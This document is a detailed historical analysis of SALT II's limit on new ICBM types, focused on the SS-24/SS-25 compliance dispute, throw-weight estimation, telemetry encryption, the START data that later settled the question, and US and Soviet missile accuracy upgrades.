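The Soviet government could not plausibly have called the SS-24 a modified SS-13. The SS-24 carried almost three times the SS-13's maximum payload over a much longer distance. The limit on reentry vehicles would also have restricted a modified SS-13 to one warhead. The SS-19 was close to the SS-24 in weight, but it had two liquid-fuel stages instead of three solid-fuel ones, and the treaty limited it to six warheads.

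The SS-25 resembled the SS-16 most closely. Weapons and Warfare's blog article *The RT-2PM Topol* describes it as a descendant of that missile, which the same bureau had designed. But SALT II banned the SS-16, so claiming it as the basis for a new missile would have been awkward. That left the SS-13 as the claimed basis, since it also had three solid-fuel stages and one warhead. The payloads listed for the SS-13 range from half that of the SS-25 to well above it, so the claim was arguable but open to challenge.

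If the Soviet Union had declared the SS-25 as its one new ICBM, it could not plausibly have presented the larger SS-24 as a modification of an existing missile. It would have had to delay the SS-24's flight tests until 1986 or openly break the rule with a ten-warhead missile. Declaring the SS-24 instead allowed it to test both missiles and limit the dispute to the SS-25.

The Soviet government seems to have settled on this approach early. Evans and Novak reported in June 1983 that it had already described the smaller missile to the United States as a follow-on to the SS-13. They were pressing Reagan to confront the Soviet Union over the missile, so their account should be read with some caution, but the Soviet government later took the same position publicly. Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, dates the announcement that the SS-24 was the permitted new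 type to 1984. If that date is right, the announcement came more than a year after the first flight, although the treaty required a report of that launch. Timbie's memorandum confirms that the Soviet government had made the announcement by March 1985.

The SS-24 entered service almost two years after the treaty expired, so the allowance covered its early tests but none of its deployment. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25, however, in 1985, while SALT II was still supposed to apply. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists argued that exploiting a loophole could gain the Soviet Union at most a few years' head start on a second ICBM. The dates support this, since waiting until January 1986 would have delayed either missile's first flight by about three years.

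### The treaty and the rival design bureaus

Historians emphasize different reasons for the Soviet decision to build both the SS-24 and the SS-25 but declare only the SS-24 as new. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SALT II allowed one new missile and the Soviet government used that allowance for the improved RT-23 (SS-24), so it officially presented the SS-25 as an upgrade of the SS-13.

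Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, puts more weight on politics within the defence industry. Most Soviet bureaus that designed strategic missiles, including Yuzhnoye, worked under the Ministry of General Machine-Building, but the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology worked under the Ministry of Defence Industry. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, had spent much of his career running the arms industry. Sokov repeats claims that Ustinov had a "soft spot" for the institute and its ministry, and that the military accepted the SS-25 before it was ready. He attributes them only to unnamed people, so they are weak evidence of Ustinov's motives.

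The Soviet leadership had approved rival missiles before. In August 1969, the Defence Council, chaired by Brezhnev, approved Yuzhnoye's modernization plans but did not reject a competing proposal from Vladimir Chelomey's bureau, according to missilery.info's *UR-100N UTTH strategic missile system with 15A35 missile*. Chelomey's proposal led to the SS-19. Podvig concludes that the government chose the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. In his view, internal factors, not necessarily arms control agreements, limited the scale of the Soviet ICBM programme.

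The American participants also doubted that the rule restricted much. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, told the Washington Post that the rule was only "a gesture" towards the limits on missile quality that the United States had wanted.

The dates support Sokov and Podvig's explanation of why the Soviet Union developed two missiles. Work on both had begun by 1977, before Vance and Gromyko discussed allowing each side one new missile, and the Soviet government cancelled neither after signing the treaty. It could possibly have complied by relying on the improved RT-23, which was supposed to serve on roads as well as in silos and on trains. But it kept developing the SS-25 alongside the road version of the RT-23.

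The treaty's test is a better explanation than rivalry for which missile the Soviet government declared, because there was no older missile that the SS-24 could plausibly match. If Ustinov had simply wanted to favour the Moscow institute, he could have tried to secure the allowance for its missile. Instead the allowance went to Yuzhnoye's SS-24, and the institute's missile had to rely on the disputed claim about the SS-13.

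Soviet officials maintained that the SS-24 was their only new ICBM. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was still defending the SS-25 as a version of the SS-13 in June 1986, shortly after Reagan announced his decision to exceed the treaty's numerical limits.

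## Whether the SS-25 was a modified SS-13 or a second new missile

The Soviet Union had declared the SS-24 as its one new type, so it had to defend the SS-25 as a modified SS-13. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a second new type, tentatively at first and then without qualification. Neither side could prove its case from an agreed document, because SALT II listed no weights for the SS-13 and Soviet officials would not release any.

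### The American charges

Reagan made the accusation officially on 23 January 1984, in a report to Congress on seven suspected breaches of arms control commitments. The White House (1984) published a fact sheet with three separate charges about the SS-25:

- It was probably a second new type.
- Its single reentry vehicle weighed less than half its throw-weight, which SALT II did not allow on an existing type with an aiming device.
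- Soviet engineers encrypted the telemetry from its test flights so heavily that they impeded verification.

American officials conceded that the evidence for a second new type was "somewhat ambiguous". They were more confident about the reentry vehicle, although they had usable data from only one test.

The SS-25 could not have broken both of the rules on weight, because the minimum for a reentry vehicle applied only to existing types of missile. American officials used that minimum as a fallback, arguing that the SS-25 was a second new type and that, even if it was a modified SS-13, its reentry vehicle was too light. They also worried about extra warheads, which the minimum was meant to prevent. As late as February 1987, they expected the Soviet Union to test a version of the SS-25 that could carry several warheads, according to the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

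In a message to Congress on 1 February 1985, the White House (1985) dropped the word "probably" from its finding that the Soviet Union had violated the limit on new types. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive that Reagan issued five days later, attributes the firmer finding to "convincing evidence" from two years of flight tests. The directive does not include either missile's weight.

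Gertz reported in February 1986 that a secret study from the previous December, after more than 20 test flights, put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's. That was ten times the difference SALT II allowed. By June, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was openly using the same figure, according to the Washington Post.

Deploying the SS-25 led to further accusations. The directive of February 1985 ordered a study of whether the missile also broke the ban on the SS-16, which it resembled most. American officials had just judged that Soviet construction at two former bases for the SS-7, an early ICBM, did not yet break the first SALT agreement. By March 1987 they had decided that the Soviet Union had broken the agreement by using such bases to support the SS-25, as Reagan told Congress in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987).

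According to the secret study of December 1985, the Soviet Union had also added SS-25s faster than it dismantled SS-11s, raising its total from the permitted 2,504 to between 2,522 and 2,544. Gertz described these as warheads, but 2,504 was the Soviet total of launchers and bombers in 1979. In a letter that August, a Soviet negotiator had denied that his country had ever exceeded the limit. The accusation gave American officials another reason to object to each SS-25 that entered service, though it had no bearing on whether the missile was new.

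### The Soviet reply

The Soviet government answered on 11 June 1985, the day after Reagan announced that he would keep observing SALT II for the time being. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* quotes its statement that "there exists no second new type of a Soviet strategic missile". According to the statement, Soviet engineers were modernizing the SS-13 strictly within the treaty, and the United States was presenting the result as a new missile to justify building the Midgetman and the MX. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’* reports that when Reagan sent Congress another report that December, the official news agency, Tass, dismissed his charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance".

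Soviet officials also accused the United States of hypocrisy. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, one diplomat in Washington argued that the United States was in no position to be strict about second new missiles while it was planning its own, the Midgetman. This was a fair point about American intentions but a weak legal defence, because the Midgetman had not flown.

Marshal Akhromeyev made the most substantial argument in June 1986, when he said that the Americans had set the SS-13's throw-weight too low and the SS-25's too high. The Washington Post mentioned only that he cited technicalities, which the United States rejected.

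If he was right about the SS-25, the charge about its reentry vehicle was also doubtful, because both charges depended on the same estimate of throw-weight. For example, a 450-kilogram reentry vehicle would be 45 percent of a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, and so too light. If the true throw-weight was 850 kilograms, the same reentry vehicle would be 53 percent of it, and heavy enough.

Some of the disagreement could have come from what each side counted. SALT II counted the device that aims and releases reentry vehicles as part of a missile's throw-weight. Guidance equipment may sit inside that device and add to throw-weight, but on an older missile without the device, similar equipment may sit on the last rocket stage and add nothing. The newer missile could then have a higher throw-weight under the treaty even if both lifted nearly the same total load. This would help the Soviet case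 only if the treaty allowed the SS-13's equipment to count as well, and the two governments had never agreed on how to treat the SS-13.

American officials sometimes used a looser idea of newness than the treaty's. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, said that the SS-25 "doesn't look anything like the SS-13", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. The secret study of December 1985 called it "a completely different missile". Both descriptions may have been accurate, but even a completely redesigned missile could pass the five percent test, and some analysts whom Time consulted thought the SS-25 might.

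The charge also had support outside Reagan's government. Thomas Longstreth of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, wanted to separate real problems from "red herrings". He told Time that the SS-25 was a real compliance problem, and that the Soviet Union was showing what it could do if arms control broke down.

### How to weigh a missile in flight

Analysts can calculate a missile's throw-weight from its thrust and acceleration, as they do its launch-weight, if they measure these just before the final stage runs out of fuel. By then the missile is little more than an almost empty stage and its payload, and it is so high that air resistance hardly matters. After correcting for gravity, analysts can divide thrust by acceleration to get the remaining mass.

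Suppose a hypothetical missile's engine produces 150,000 newtons of thrust and accelerates the missile at 100 m/s². The missile's remaining mass is then 1,500 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 500 kilograms, the payload weighs 1,000 kilograms.

Small errors in estimating thrust and the weight of the empty stage can add up to a significant error in payload, because analysts calculate the payload by subtracting the stage's weight from the total mass. If they put the thrust three percent too high, they get a total mass of 1,545 kilograms instead of 1,500. If they also think the empty stage weighs 450 kilograms instead of 500, they get a payload of 1,095 kilograms instead of 1,000, which is almost ten percent too high.

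A radar can provide a separate check by tracking the reentry vehicle as the atmosphere slows it down. A heavy object loses speed more gradually than a light one of the same shape:

mass = (air density × speed² × drag coefficient × frontal area) ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The drag coefficient depends on the object's shape. Frontal area grows with the square of the diameter, so an analyst who overestimates the diameter by five percent will overestimate the mass by about ten percent. This method also estimates the mass of only the reentry vehicle, leaving out the aiming device and any decoys, which also count towards throw-weight.

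Comparing the SS-25 with the SS-13 was also difficult because the SS-13 first flew in 1966, and its improved version in January 1970, when American monitoring was less capable. Cobra Dane, the large American radar at Shemya, began operating only in 1977. Later training launches could have given analysts better data on the SS-13, but if they did not, the SS-13 figures would have remained uncertain even with 20 good observations of the SS-25.

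An error of more than five percent was therefore quite plausible, and accusing the Soviet Union over an apparent difference of ten percent would have been risky, but the Americans estimated a difference of 50 percent. The table assumes that the SS-25's real throw-weight was exactly five percent above the SS-13's, the most SALT II allowed, and that analysts underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's by the same percentage.

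| Error in each estimate | Apparent increase in throw-weight |
|---|---|
| None | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 16 percent |
| 10 percent | 28 percent |
| 15 percent | 42 percent |
| 18 percent | 51 percent |

For Akhromeyev to be right, the Americans would have had to be wrong by about 18 percent on both missiles, in opposite directions. If they were right about the SS-25, they would have had to underestimate the SS-13 by 30 percent. The age of the SS-13 data makes such an error possible, but it would be too large for an ordinary margin of error to explain.

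### Encrypted telemetry

Analysts cannot determine a missile's weight from its acceleration alone. If one missile is 20 percent heavier than another but its engine produces 20 percent more thrust, the two accelerate at the same rate. Without telemetry from inside the engine, analysts have to estimate thrust from other evidence, such as the missile's size and the likely properties of its fuel.

A missile under test usually transmitted telemetry on 40 to 60 channels, according to the Washington Post, and Soviet engineers had been encrypting some of them since the mid-1970s. The subject was so sensitive that for several years American negotiators were forbidden to mention telemetry, even though they were trying to restrict concealment. They could discuss it only after a Soviet negotiator had used the word.

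The Americans thought the Soviet Union would never accept a complete ban on encryption, so they did not ask for one and settled for a ban on encryption that impeded verification. They admitted at the time that deciding which encryption was permitted was a "judgment call," and officials in Reagan's government later admitted it too.

Soviet encryption reportedly increased sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the former American negotiator, linked this to the United States' announcement that it would not ratify the treaty, though he called that his "subjective view". The Soviet government insisted that it was staying within the rules.

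Officials told the Washington Post that encryption was heaviest on the SS-25. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* put the encrypted share of the missile's test data at more than 90 percent, but the figure needs some caution because the foundation was campaigning against Soviet conduct. Reagan's secret directive of February 1987 referred to "almost total" encryption of Soviet missile telemetry, but the public report the next month called it "extensive".

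In *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, Gertz (1985) described a secret 1984 American report on the consequences. The report concluded that the United States had no other normally available source for the missing data on the SS-24, the SS-25 or the SS-N-20, the Typhoon submarine's missile.

American officials argued that encryption kept them from checking whether the SS-25 complied with the treaty, but also that they had convincing evidence from its throw-weight that it did not. Both claims could be true if the remaining data were good enough to reveal a 50 percent difference in throw-weight but too poor to measure a five percent one. However, the stronger their evidence on throw-weight was, the harder it was to show that encryption had impeded verification of that limit. The encryption charge was probably stronger for the reentry vehicle, since the Americans had data from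 only one flight.

The United States also accused the Soviet Union of hiding the missile on the ground. According to Gertz's 1986 article, Soviet officials said in 1984 that their forces were under strict orders not to camouflage missiles or launchers. American analysts replied that they had never seen an uncovered SS-25 canister with its launcher at the Plesetsk test site. Reagan's report of March 1987 lists this concealment, the SS-25 itself, and the encryption as separate violations, but omits the charge about the reentry vehicle's weight.

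### What the START declarations settle

In July 1991 the two governments signed START, which cut their strategic forces, and exchanged the technical data that SALT II had lacked. The Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25.

By those figures, the SS-25 had 67 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13. The five percent test would have limited a modified SS-13 to 630 kilograms. The American estimate of a 50 percent difference looks low, and Akhromeyev's complaint that the Americans had exaggerated the difference looks wrong.

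Both missiles had three solid-fuel stages and were roughly 21 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. But the commonly published launch-weights are about 51 tonnes for the SS-13 and 45 tonnes for the SS-25, a drop of about 12 percent. If these figures are right, the SS-25 was also too light to count as a modified SS-13. SALT II allowed a drop that large only if it came from a smaller payload, and the SS-25's payload was bigger.

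START measured throw-weight somewhat differently from SALT II. It used "accountable throw-weight", a specially defined term in the Federation of American Scientists copy of the treaty documents, while SALT II counted the payload on board. The difference could matter because a missile can carry more over a shorter distance. Published payloads for the SS-13 run from 0.5 to 1.4 tonnes depending on range, and the declared 600 kilograms is near the bottom, so it probably refers to a long flight. If Soviet crews had flown the SS-13 with a much heavier load before May 1979, its throw-weight under SALT II could have been higher.

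For an SS-25 with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms to count as a modified SS-13, the SS-13's throw-weight had to be at least 952 kilograms, 59 percent more than the Soviet Union later declared. The new definition leaves a small chance that the Soviet argument was correct, but no Soviet official is known to have given a figure that would support it. The SS-25 was very probably a second new type.

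The declarations are less useful for judging the other two charges. With a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, the SS-25 needed a reentry vehicle of at least 500 kilograms to satisfy the rule for existing types, but the throw-weight figures do not show whether it had one. They also cannot show how much telemetry the United States needed in the early 1980s.

The names in START are weaker evidence than the weights. Article III of the State Department's *START Treaty* lists the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate existing types, under the Soviet designations RS-12 and RS-12M. Soviet negotiators accepted that separation, but for a new treaty with its own counting rules, and the M still suggested a modification. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian specialists had less reason to defend the old position. An analysis from Moscow's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies counts the SS-24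 and SS-25 as two new types that the Soviet Union deployed in the 1980s.

START also dealt with the causes of the dispute by banning most encryption of telemetry and requiring each side to give the other recordings of its test flights. With declared weights and readable data, the two sides would at least have started any later dispute of this kind from the same numbers.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

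In the 1980s the two governments had to take the dispute to the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva. American delegates raised the SS-25 there before Reagan published his first report, and kept raising it for three years. The Soviet delegates did not change their position, and the commission had no power to decide who was right.

Gertz's 1985 article describes an exchange about telemetry from an SS-25 test. When the Americans asked why the Soviet Union had concealed data, a Soviet commissioner denied that it had. He added that neither country had "strict obligations" under a treaty that was never ratified, then asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up.

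This request seemed reasonable, since the Soviet side could hardly correct the problem without knowing which data the Americans were missing. But a list of the missing data would also have shown what American listening posts could and could not intercept, and the United States refused to supply one. Under the rule, the accusing side therefore could not prove its case without exposing gaps in its own intelligence.

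In *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the commission, Everard puts more of the blame on Washington. Everard argues that Reagan's government played down the commission between 1981 and 1985 and failed to use it to resolve disputes, while public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. The White House maintained that it had tried the commission and diplomatic channels and that the Soviet Union had taken no corrective action. Both accounts have some merit. A quieter discussion might have produced more information about the SS-13, but it is hard to see what compromise could have settled the dispute over the SS-25 once the Soviet Union had decided to deploy it.

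### From proportionate response to the end of observance

On 3 June 1985 Reagan met his senior advisers to decide whether to keep observing SALT II. A new Trident submarine was about to enter service, and to stay within the treaty's limits the United States would have to remove an older Poseidon submarine. The minutes of the National Security Council meeting record five options.

Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to keep the restraints and send a moderate signal about Soviet violations. He thought abandoning the treaty could hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, which already had open production lines and a working mobile ICBM. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wanted the United States to stop considering itself bound by the treaty when it expired in December, and to replace it with its own policy. CIA Director William Casey doubted that SALT II was restraining the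 Soviet Union at all.

General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that keeping or removing the old submarines would make little difference to the outcome of a war, as long as the rest of the modernization plan went ahead. He called the question largely political.

Reagan asked how to answer people who pointed out that the Soviet Union had dismantled 755 weapons systems and the United States only 294. Vessey replied that the Soviet Union had been removing much older missiles without MIRVs to make room for modern ones.

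On 10 June Reagan took a position close to Shultz's. He would dismantle the submarine Sam Rayburn and give the Soviet Union more time to correct its violations. Later decisions would depend on Soviet behaviour, and he reserved the right to make "appropriate and proportionate responses". The offer made little sense for the SS-25, because he also called it an irreversible violation. The Soviet Union could have satisfied him only by withdrawing a missile it was about to field.

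Soviet officials notified the United States in October 1985 that they had deployed the SS-25. By 1 June 1986, Weinberger had counted 72 of them and called each one "a violation".

Reagan ended the policy on 27 May 1986. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, announced that the United States would in future base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on SALT limits. He cited the SS-25, encrypted telemetry and a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that he said broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. His immediate measures were:

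- The Air Force would go on equipping B-52 bombers with cruise missiles beyond the 130 that the United States could have within SALT II's limits, without dismantling anything to compensate.
- The Pentagon would speed up work on an advanced cruise missile.
- By November it would report on the options for basing 50 more MXs and for the design of the Midgetman.

He still retired two more Poseidon submarines that summer. Their reactors were running out of fuel, and he judged that an overhaul was not worth the money. The United States therefore stayed within the treaty's numerical limits for another six months.

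A secret version of the decision went further. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 227* ordered the Pentagon to preserve the option of denying the Soviet Union sensitive data. It also told the Pentagon to recommend, by the end of June, a policy on encrypting American telemetry, a practice Reagan's government had condemned for more than two years. The directive exempted the Trident II missile and forbade any public statement on the subject.

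Reagan later told Congress that Soviet violations were the primary reason for his decision. They were certainly his main public justification, and the SS-25 was among the clearest of them. But he also called SALT II fundamentally flawed, and it had passed its expiry date five months earlier. Weinberger had argued a year before that the United States should stop observing the treaty after that date. Even if the Soviet Union had never built the SS-25, Reagan's government would have had other complaints, and several officials would still have wanted to abandon the treaty. The missile made it much harder for Shultz and others to argue for keeping to it.

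The Standing Consultative Commission held a special session in July 1986 at the Soviet Union's request. The Americans promised that, unless the threat changed significantly, they would not deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. They also repeated Reagan's invitation to agree on mutual restraint, which the Soviet delegation turned down.

On 28 November 1986 the Air Force deployed its 131st bomber with cruise missiles, which put the United States over SALT II's combined limit on such bombers and launchers of multiple-warhead missiles. Reagan left Soviet conduct under SALT II out of the detailed findings in his report to Congress the following March, on the grounds that the United States was no longer observing the treaty.

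## Upgrades to missiles already in service and the shift to submarine missiles

While the two governments argued about the SS-25, each was making its older missiles much more dangerous to the other's silos. SALT II did little to prevent this because most of the gain came from accuracy, which the five percent test did not measure. The one-new-type rule also did not cover cruise missiles or, after Gromyko's offer of July 1978, submarine missiles.

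### Why accuracy mattered more than size

A hardened silo survives unless a warhead explodes very close to it. The usual measure of accuracy is the miss distance, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), a one-megaton warhead with a miss distance of 1,200 feet (366 metres) had less than a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. At 600 feet, the chance was almost 90 percent.

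A larger explosion could achieve the same result, but it would have to be eight times as powerful. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the yield, so doubling that distance takes 2 × 2 × 2 times the yield. A standard approximation shows why this is worth as much as halving the miss distance:

chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((r ÷ d)²)

Here r is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and d is the miss distance. If r is 1,080 feet for one megaton, the formula gives a 43 percent chance of destroying the silo at a miss distance of 1,200 feet and an 89 percent chance at 600 feet, which fits the published example. For eight megatons, r is 2,160 feet, and the chance at 1,200 feet is also 89 percent.

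An eight-megaton warhead took up much of a missile's payload. Soviet designers planned the last version of the SS-18 to carry either one 8.3-megaton warhead or ten 0.8-megaton warheads, according to Podvig. Better guidance added little weight and made every warhead on the missile more accurate, but yield still mattered. According to the Congressional Budget Office, a 20-kiloton warhead with a miss distance of 600 feet had less than a 20 percent chance of destroying the same silo.

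### The Minuteman III

The US Air Force began by upgrading the Minuteman III's guidance software and hardware. It tested the upgrade in July 1976 and brought it into service in July 1979, a month after Carter signed SALT II, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. The New York Review of Books put the missile's miss distance at 600 to 800 feet while the Air Force was still installing the new software.

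The second upgrade was a new reentry vehicle, the Mk 12A, which carried a new warhead. Work on the warhead started in July 1974, and factories produced it from August 1979 to October 1982. Its yield was roughly double that of the old warhead, up from 170 kilotons to 335 by the Nuclear Weapon Archive's figure. CSIS, a Washington research institute, puts it at 300 to 350 kilotons.

The Congressional Budget Office used a miss distance of 700 feet for the old reentry vehicle and 600 feet for the new one, the Mk 12A. The 100-foot improvement was a shaky assumption, because the 700-foot figure came from a magazine article that had already assumed the missile carried the Mk 12A. The increase in yield is much better established.

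Better guidance and the Mk 12A warhead together made the Minuteman III considerably more effective against Soviet ICBMs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 550 Minuteman IIIs with improved guidance and the old warheads could destroy about 43 percent of Soviet ICBMs in a first strike, and about 64 percent if every missile carried the Mk 12A. The Pentagon did not plan to fit the Mk 12A to the whole force, so the actual gain was smaller. The office estimated that 300 MXs could destroy about 92 percent.

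None of this used the American allowance of one new ICBM. The treaty set a minimum weight for reentry vehicles on existing missiles but no maximum yield. Heavier reentry vehicles would have added to throw-weight, and an increase of more than five percent would have made the missile a new type. Five percent of the Minuteman III's 1.15-tonne payload is about 57 kilograms, so each of its three reentry vehicles could gain about 19 kilograms if nothing else in the payload changed.

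The Mk 12A made each warhead more powerful without adding any, so it also fitted the American promise to keep the missile to three reentry vehicles instead of the seven tested. The Department of Defense's options paper of April 1979 included the Mk 12A even in the cheapest programme, which had no new ICBM. Under that programme, the Air Force could also replace ageing propellant in its missiles, as the treaty permitted.

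The United States could also have built up its force by putting Minuteman IIIs in more silos. In June 1980 the Senate Armed Services Committee authorized the Air Force to put 100 of them in silos that held the single-warhead Minuteman II, which would have added 200 warheads. The one-new-type rule allowed this, but the treaty's ceiling of 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles limited it. In a memorandum for Brzezinski, *SASC Action on FY–81 Strategic Programs Budget*, Welch calculated that the added missiles would bring the United States to that ceiling in the spring of 1982 instead of December 1984.

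The Air Force would then probably have had to dismantle Minuteman III launchers to make room for new Trident submarines. Welch saw almost no chance that the agreed procedures would let the Air Force turn the silos back into Minuteman II silos. Under SALT II, it would have had a net loss of 100 "perfectly good" Minuteman IIs by 1985.

### The later SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19

The Soviet Union upgraded all three of its MIRVed ICBMs at once. It began developing the improved versions in 1976 and flight-testing them in October 1977, nineteen months before the treaty's cut-off date.

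Podvig reports that most of the changes were to the guidance system and the stage that aims and releases the warheads. The rest of the missile hardly changed, and crews could upgrade some missiles in their silos by replacing the front section. The SS-18 also went from eight warheads to ten.

Miss distance fell from 700 metres to 370 on the SS-18, and from 650 metres to between 350 and 430 on the SS-19. Against a silo, the SS-18's improvement had almost the same effect as a sevenfold increase in yield. The SS-19's improvement had the same effect as multiplying its yield by between three and a half and six and a half, although its warheads stayed at 0.4 megatons. These figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres. In a real attack the missiles would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres, so the misses would probably have been larger.

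The new versions replaced the old ones quickly. By 1984 the Soviet Union had 278 improved SS-18s with ten warheads each, 360 improved SS-19s with six and 140 improved SS-17s with four. Those 778 missiles carried 5,500 warheads, about six times as many as the SS-24 force carried at its peak.

The treaty treated all three improved versions as existing missiles because they had flown before 1 May 1979. They did not need the five percent margin, and any later changes would have been measured against them. Even committed opponents of Soviet policy do not seem to have called them new types. In September 1985 a group of senators who supported Reagan sent him a list of 32 Soviet violations that they said his administration had confirmed, along with 22 more from press reports. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985) does not list the improved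 SS-18 or SS-19 as new types.

The senators accused the Soviet Union of putting 12 to 14 warheads on each SS-18, when SALT II allowed ten, and cited a reported intelligence estimate. The charge is doubtful because the Soviet papers that Podvig used list no version with more than ten. The senators also complained that the Soviet Union was developing a heavier successor to the SS-18, which the treaty would have banned outright.

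The Soviet Union replaced the improved SS-18 with another version of the same missile. Work on the new version began in 1983, and it entered service in 1988, after both governments had stopped treating SALT II as a limit. It carried ten 0.8-megaton warheads and had a miss distance of 220 metres.

American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Analysts mistook the versions first tested in 1977 for a more advanced generation they had expected in the early to mid-1980s, and estimated a miss distance of 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners' own figure was 350 to 400 metres. In 1985 American analysts raised their estimate for the SS-19 from about 220 metres to about 390, close to the Soviet figure. If SALT II had limited accuracy, the United States might have spent several years accusing the Soviet Union of an improvement it had not made.

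The Soviet Union also left unused one permitted improvement, a reentry vehicle that could steer itself towards its target. Soviet engineers were developing it in the late 1970s, and officials considered deploying it between 1977 and 1979 but dropped the idea for the missiles of that period. Podvig takes this decision as evidence that the Soviet leadership was not seeking the ability to destroy American silos in a first strike.

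The Soviet Union put much of its effort into helping missiles survive an attack. Engineers redesigned guidance electronics to withstand radiation, finishing most of this work by 1985 or 1986. They also strengthened silos, and the number able to withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch rose from 334 in 1979 to 424 in 1985. SALT II barred both countries from enlarging a silo by more than 32 percent of its original volume but set no limit on its strength.

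### Old missiles compared with new ones

The table compares how well one warhead of each kind could destroy a silo. The score is the yield raised to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of the miss distance, and scaled so that the first SS-19 scores 1. The Soviet figures come from Podvig, and the American ones come mainly from the Congressional Budget Office, which relied on press estimates and projections. Comparisons between the two countries are therefore less reliable than comparisons within one.

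| Weapon | Yield of each warhead | Miss distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19, first version | 400 kilotons | 650 m | 1 |
| SS-19, improved | 400 kilotons | 350–430 m | 2.3–3.4 |
| SS-18, first version | 400 kilotons or 1 megaton | 700 m | 0.9 or 1.6 |
| SS-18, improved | 500 kilotons | 370 m | 3.6 |
| SS-18, 1988 version | 800 kilotons | 220 m | 14 |
| SS-24, silo version | 400 kilotons | 220 m | 9 |
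| Minuteman III with Mk 12 | 170 kilotons | 213 m | 5 |
| Minuteman III with Mk 12A | 335 kilotons | 183 m | 11 |
| MX (projected) | 350 kilotons | 122 m | 26 |
| Air-launched cruise missile (projected) | 200 kilotons | 91 m | 32 |

The 1988 SS-18 scores higher than the SS-24, the Soviet Union's one new type, because it was large enough to carry ten warheads with twice the yield of the SS-24's. The two missiles had the same miss distance. Development of both final versions began in 1983, when Soviet guidance technology had already improved, and engineers could put the better guidance in an old type of missile as well as a new one.

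The MX was a clear improvement over the Minuteman III, with a score more than twice as high and ten warheads instead of three. But this improvement also came largely from guidance, since the projected MX warhead had about the same yield as the Minuteman III's Mk 12A.

Few of these improvements depended on the five percent margin. The test did not cover the Minuteman III's new guidance system or the yield of its new warheads, and it could have affected the Mk 12A only through weight. The improved Soviet missiles of 1977 did not need the margin because they had flown before the cut-off. The SS-25 was the main missile whose legality depended on the percentages, and it very probably exceeded them.

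### Submarine missiles

The Soviet Union relied on ICBMs far more than the United States did. The Congressional Budget Office counted only about 22 percent of American strategic warheads on ICBMs in 1977, and just over half on submarines. It projected that ICBMs would carry 80 percent of Soviet warheads in 1985. A limit on new ICBMs therefore affected most of the Soviet force but only about a fifth of the American one. The United States already relied heavily on submarines before the treaty, so SALT II cannot have caused that reliance.

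SALT II limited each submarine missile to fourteen reentry vehicles. According to the American Presidency Project's copy of the treaty, the missiles also could not exceed the SS-19 in launch-weight or throw-weight. Within those limits, each country could develop as many new types as it liked.

The US Navy was already considering Trident II, which the Congressional Budget Office described in January 1978 as in research and development and possibly ready in the mid-to-late 1980s. Press reports had suggested it might carry fourteen 150-kiloton warheads or seven Mk 12As. A submarine missile is harder to aim than one in a silo because its starting position and speed are less certain. The Navy could correct for this with navigation satellites, but the missile would then depend on satellites that an enemy might attack.

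Funding for the Trident II submarine missile rose after 1979 but remained small, which suggests that the limit on ICBMs did not push the United States towards submarine missiles. The Department of Defense's annual report of January 1980 listed $5 million for Trident II research in fiscal year 1979, $25.6 million in 1980 and a proposed $36.4 million in 1981. The department described this as a "modest" effort and had not yet decided whether to build a new missile or improve Trident I.

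The choice of the MX may have delayed Trident II. Of the five programmes in the Department of Defense's options paper, only the one based on the common missile would have put Trident II on submarines, starting in fiscal year 1987. The other four, including all three with an MX, kept Trident I. Carter chose the MX, and Trident II entered service in 1990. The treaty left the Navy free to build Trident II later, but there is little sign that the limit on ICBMs sped up its development.

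The Soviet SS-N-20, the Typhoon submarine's missile, also predated the treaty. Soviet negotiators had tried to protect it in 1978, so the Soviet Union had evidently planned to build it whatever limit was set on ICBMs.

The SS-N-23 probably benefited more from the freedom to develop new submarine missiles. An American proposal of July 1978 would have limited each side to one new type, and the SS-N-23 would have been the second Soviet one, after the SS-N-20. It could hardly have passed as a modification of the older SS-N-18, which had a much smaller throw-weight. The Soviet Union later declared 2.8 tonnes for the SS-N-23 and 1.65 tonnes for the SS-N-18 under START.

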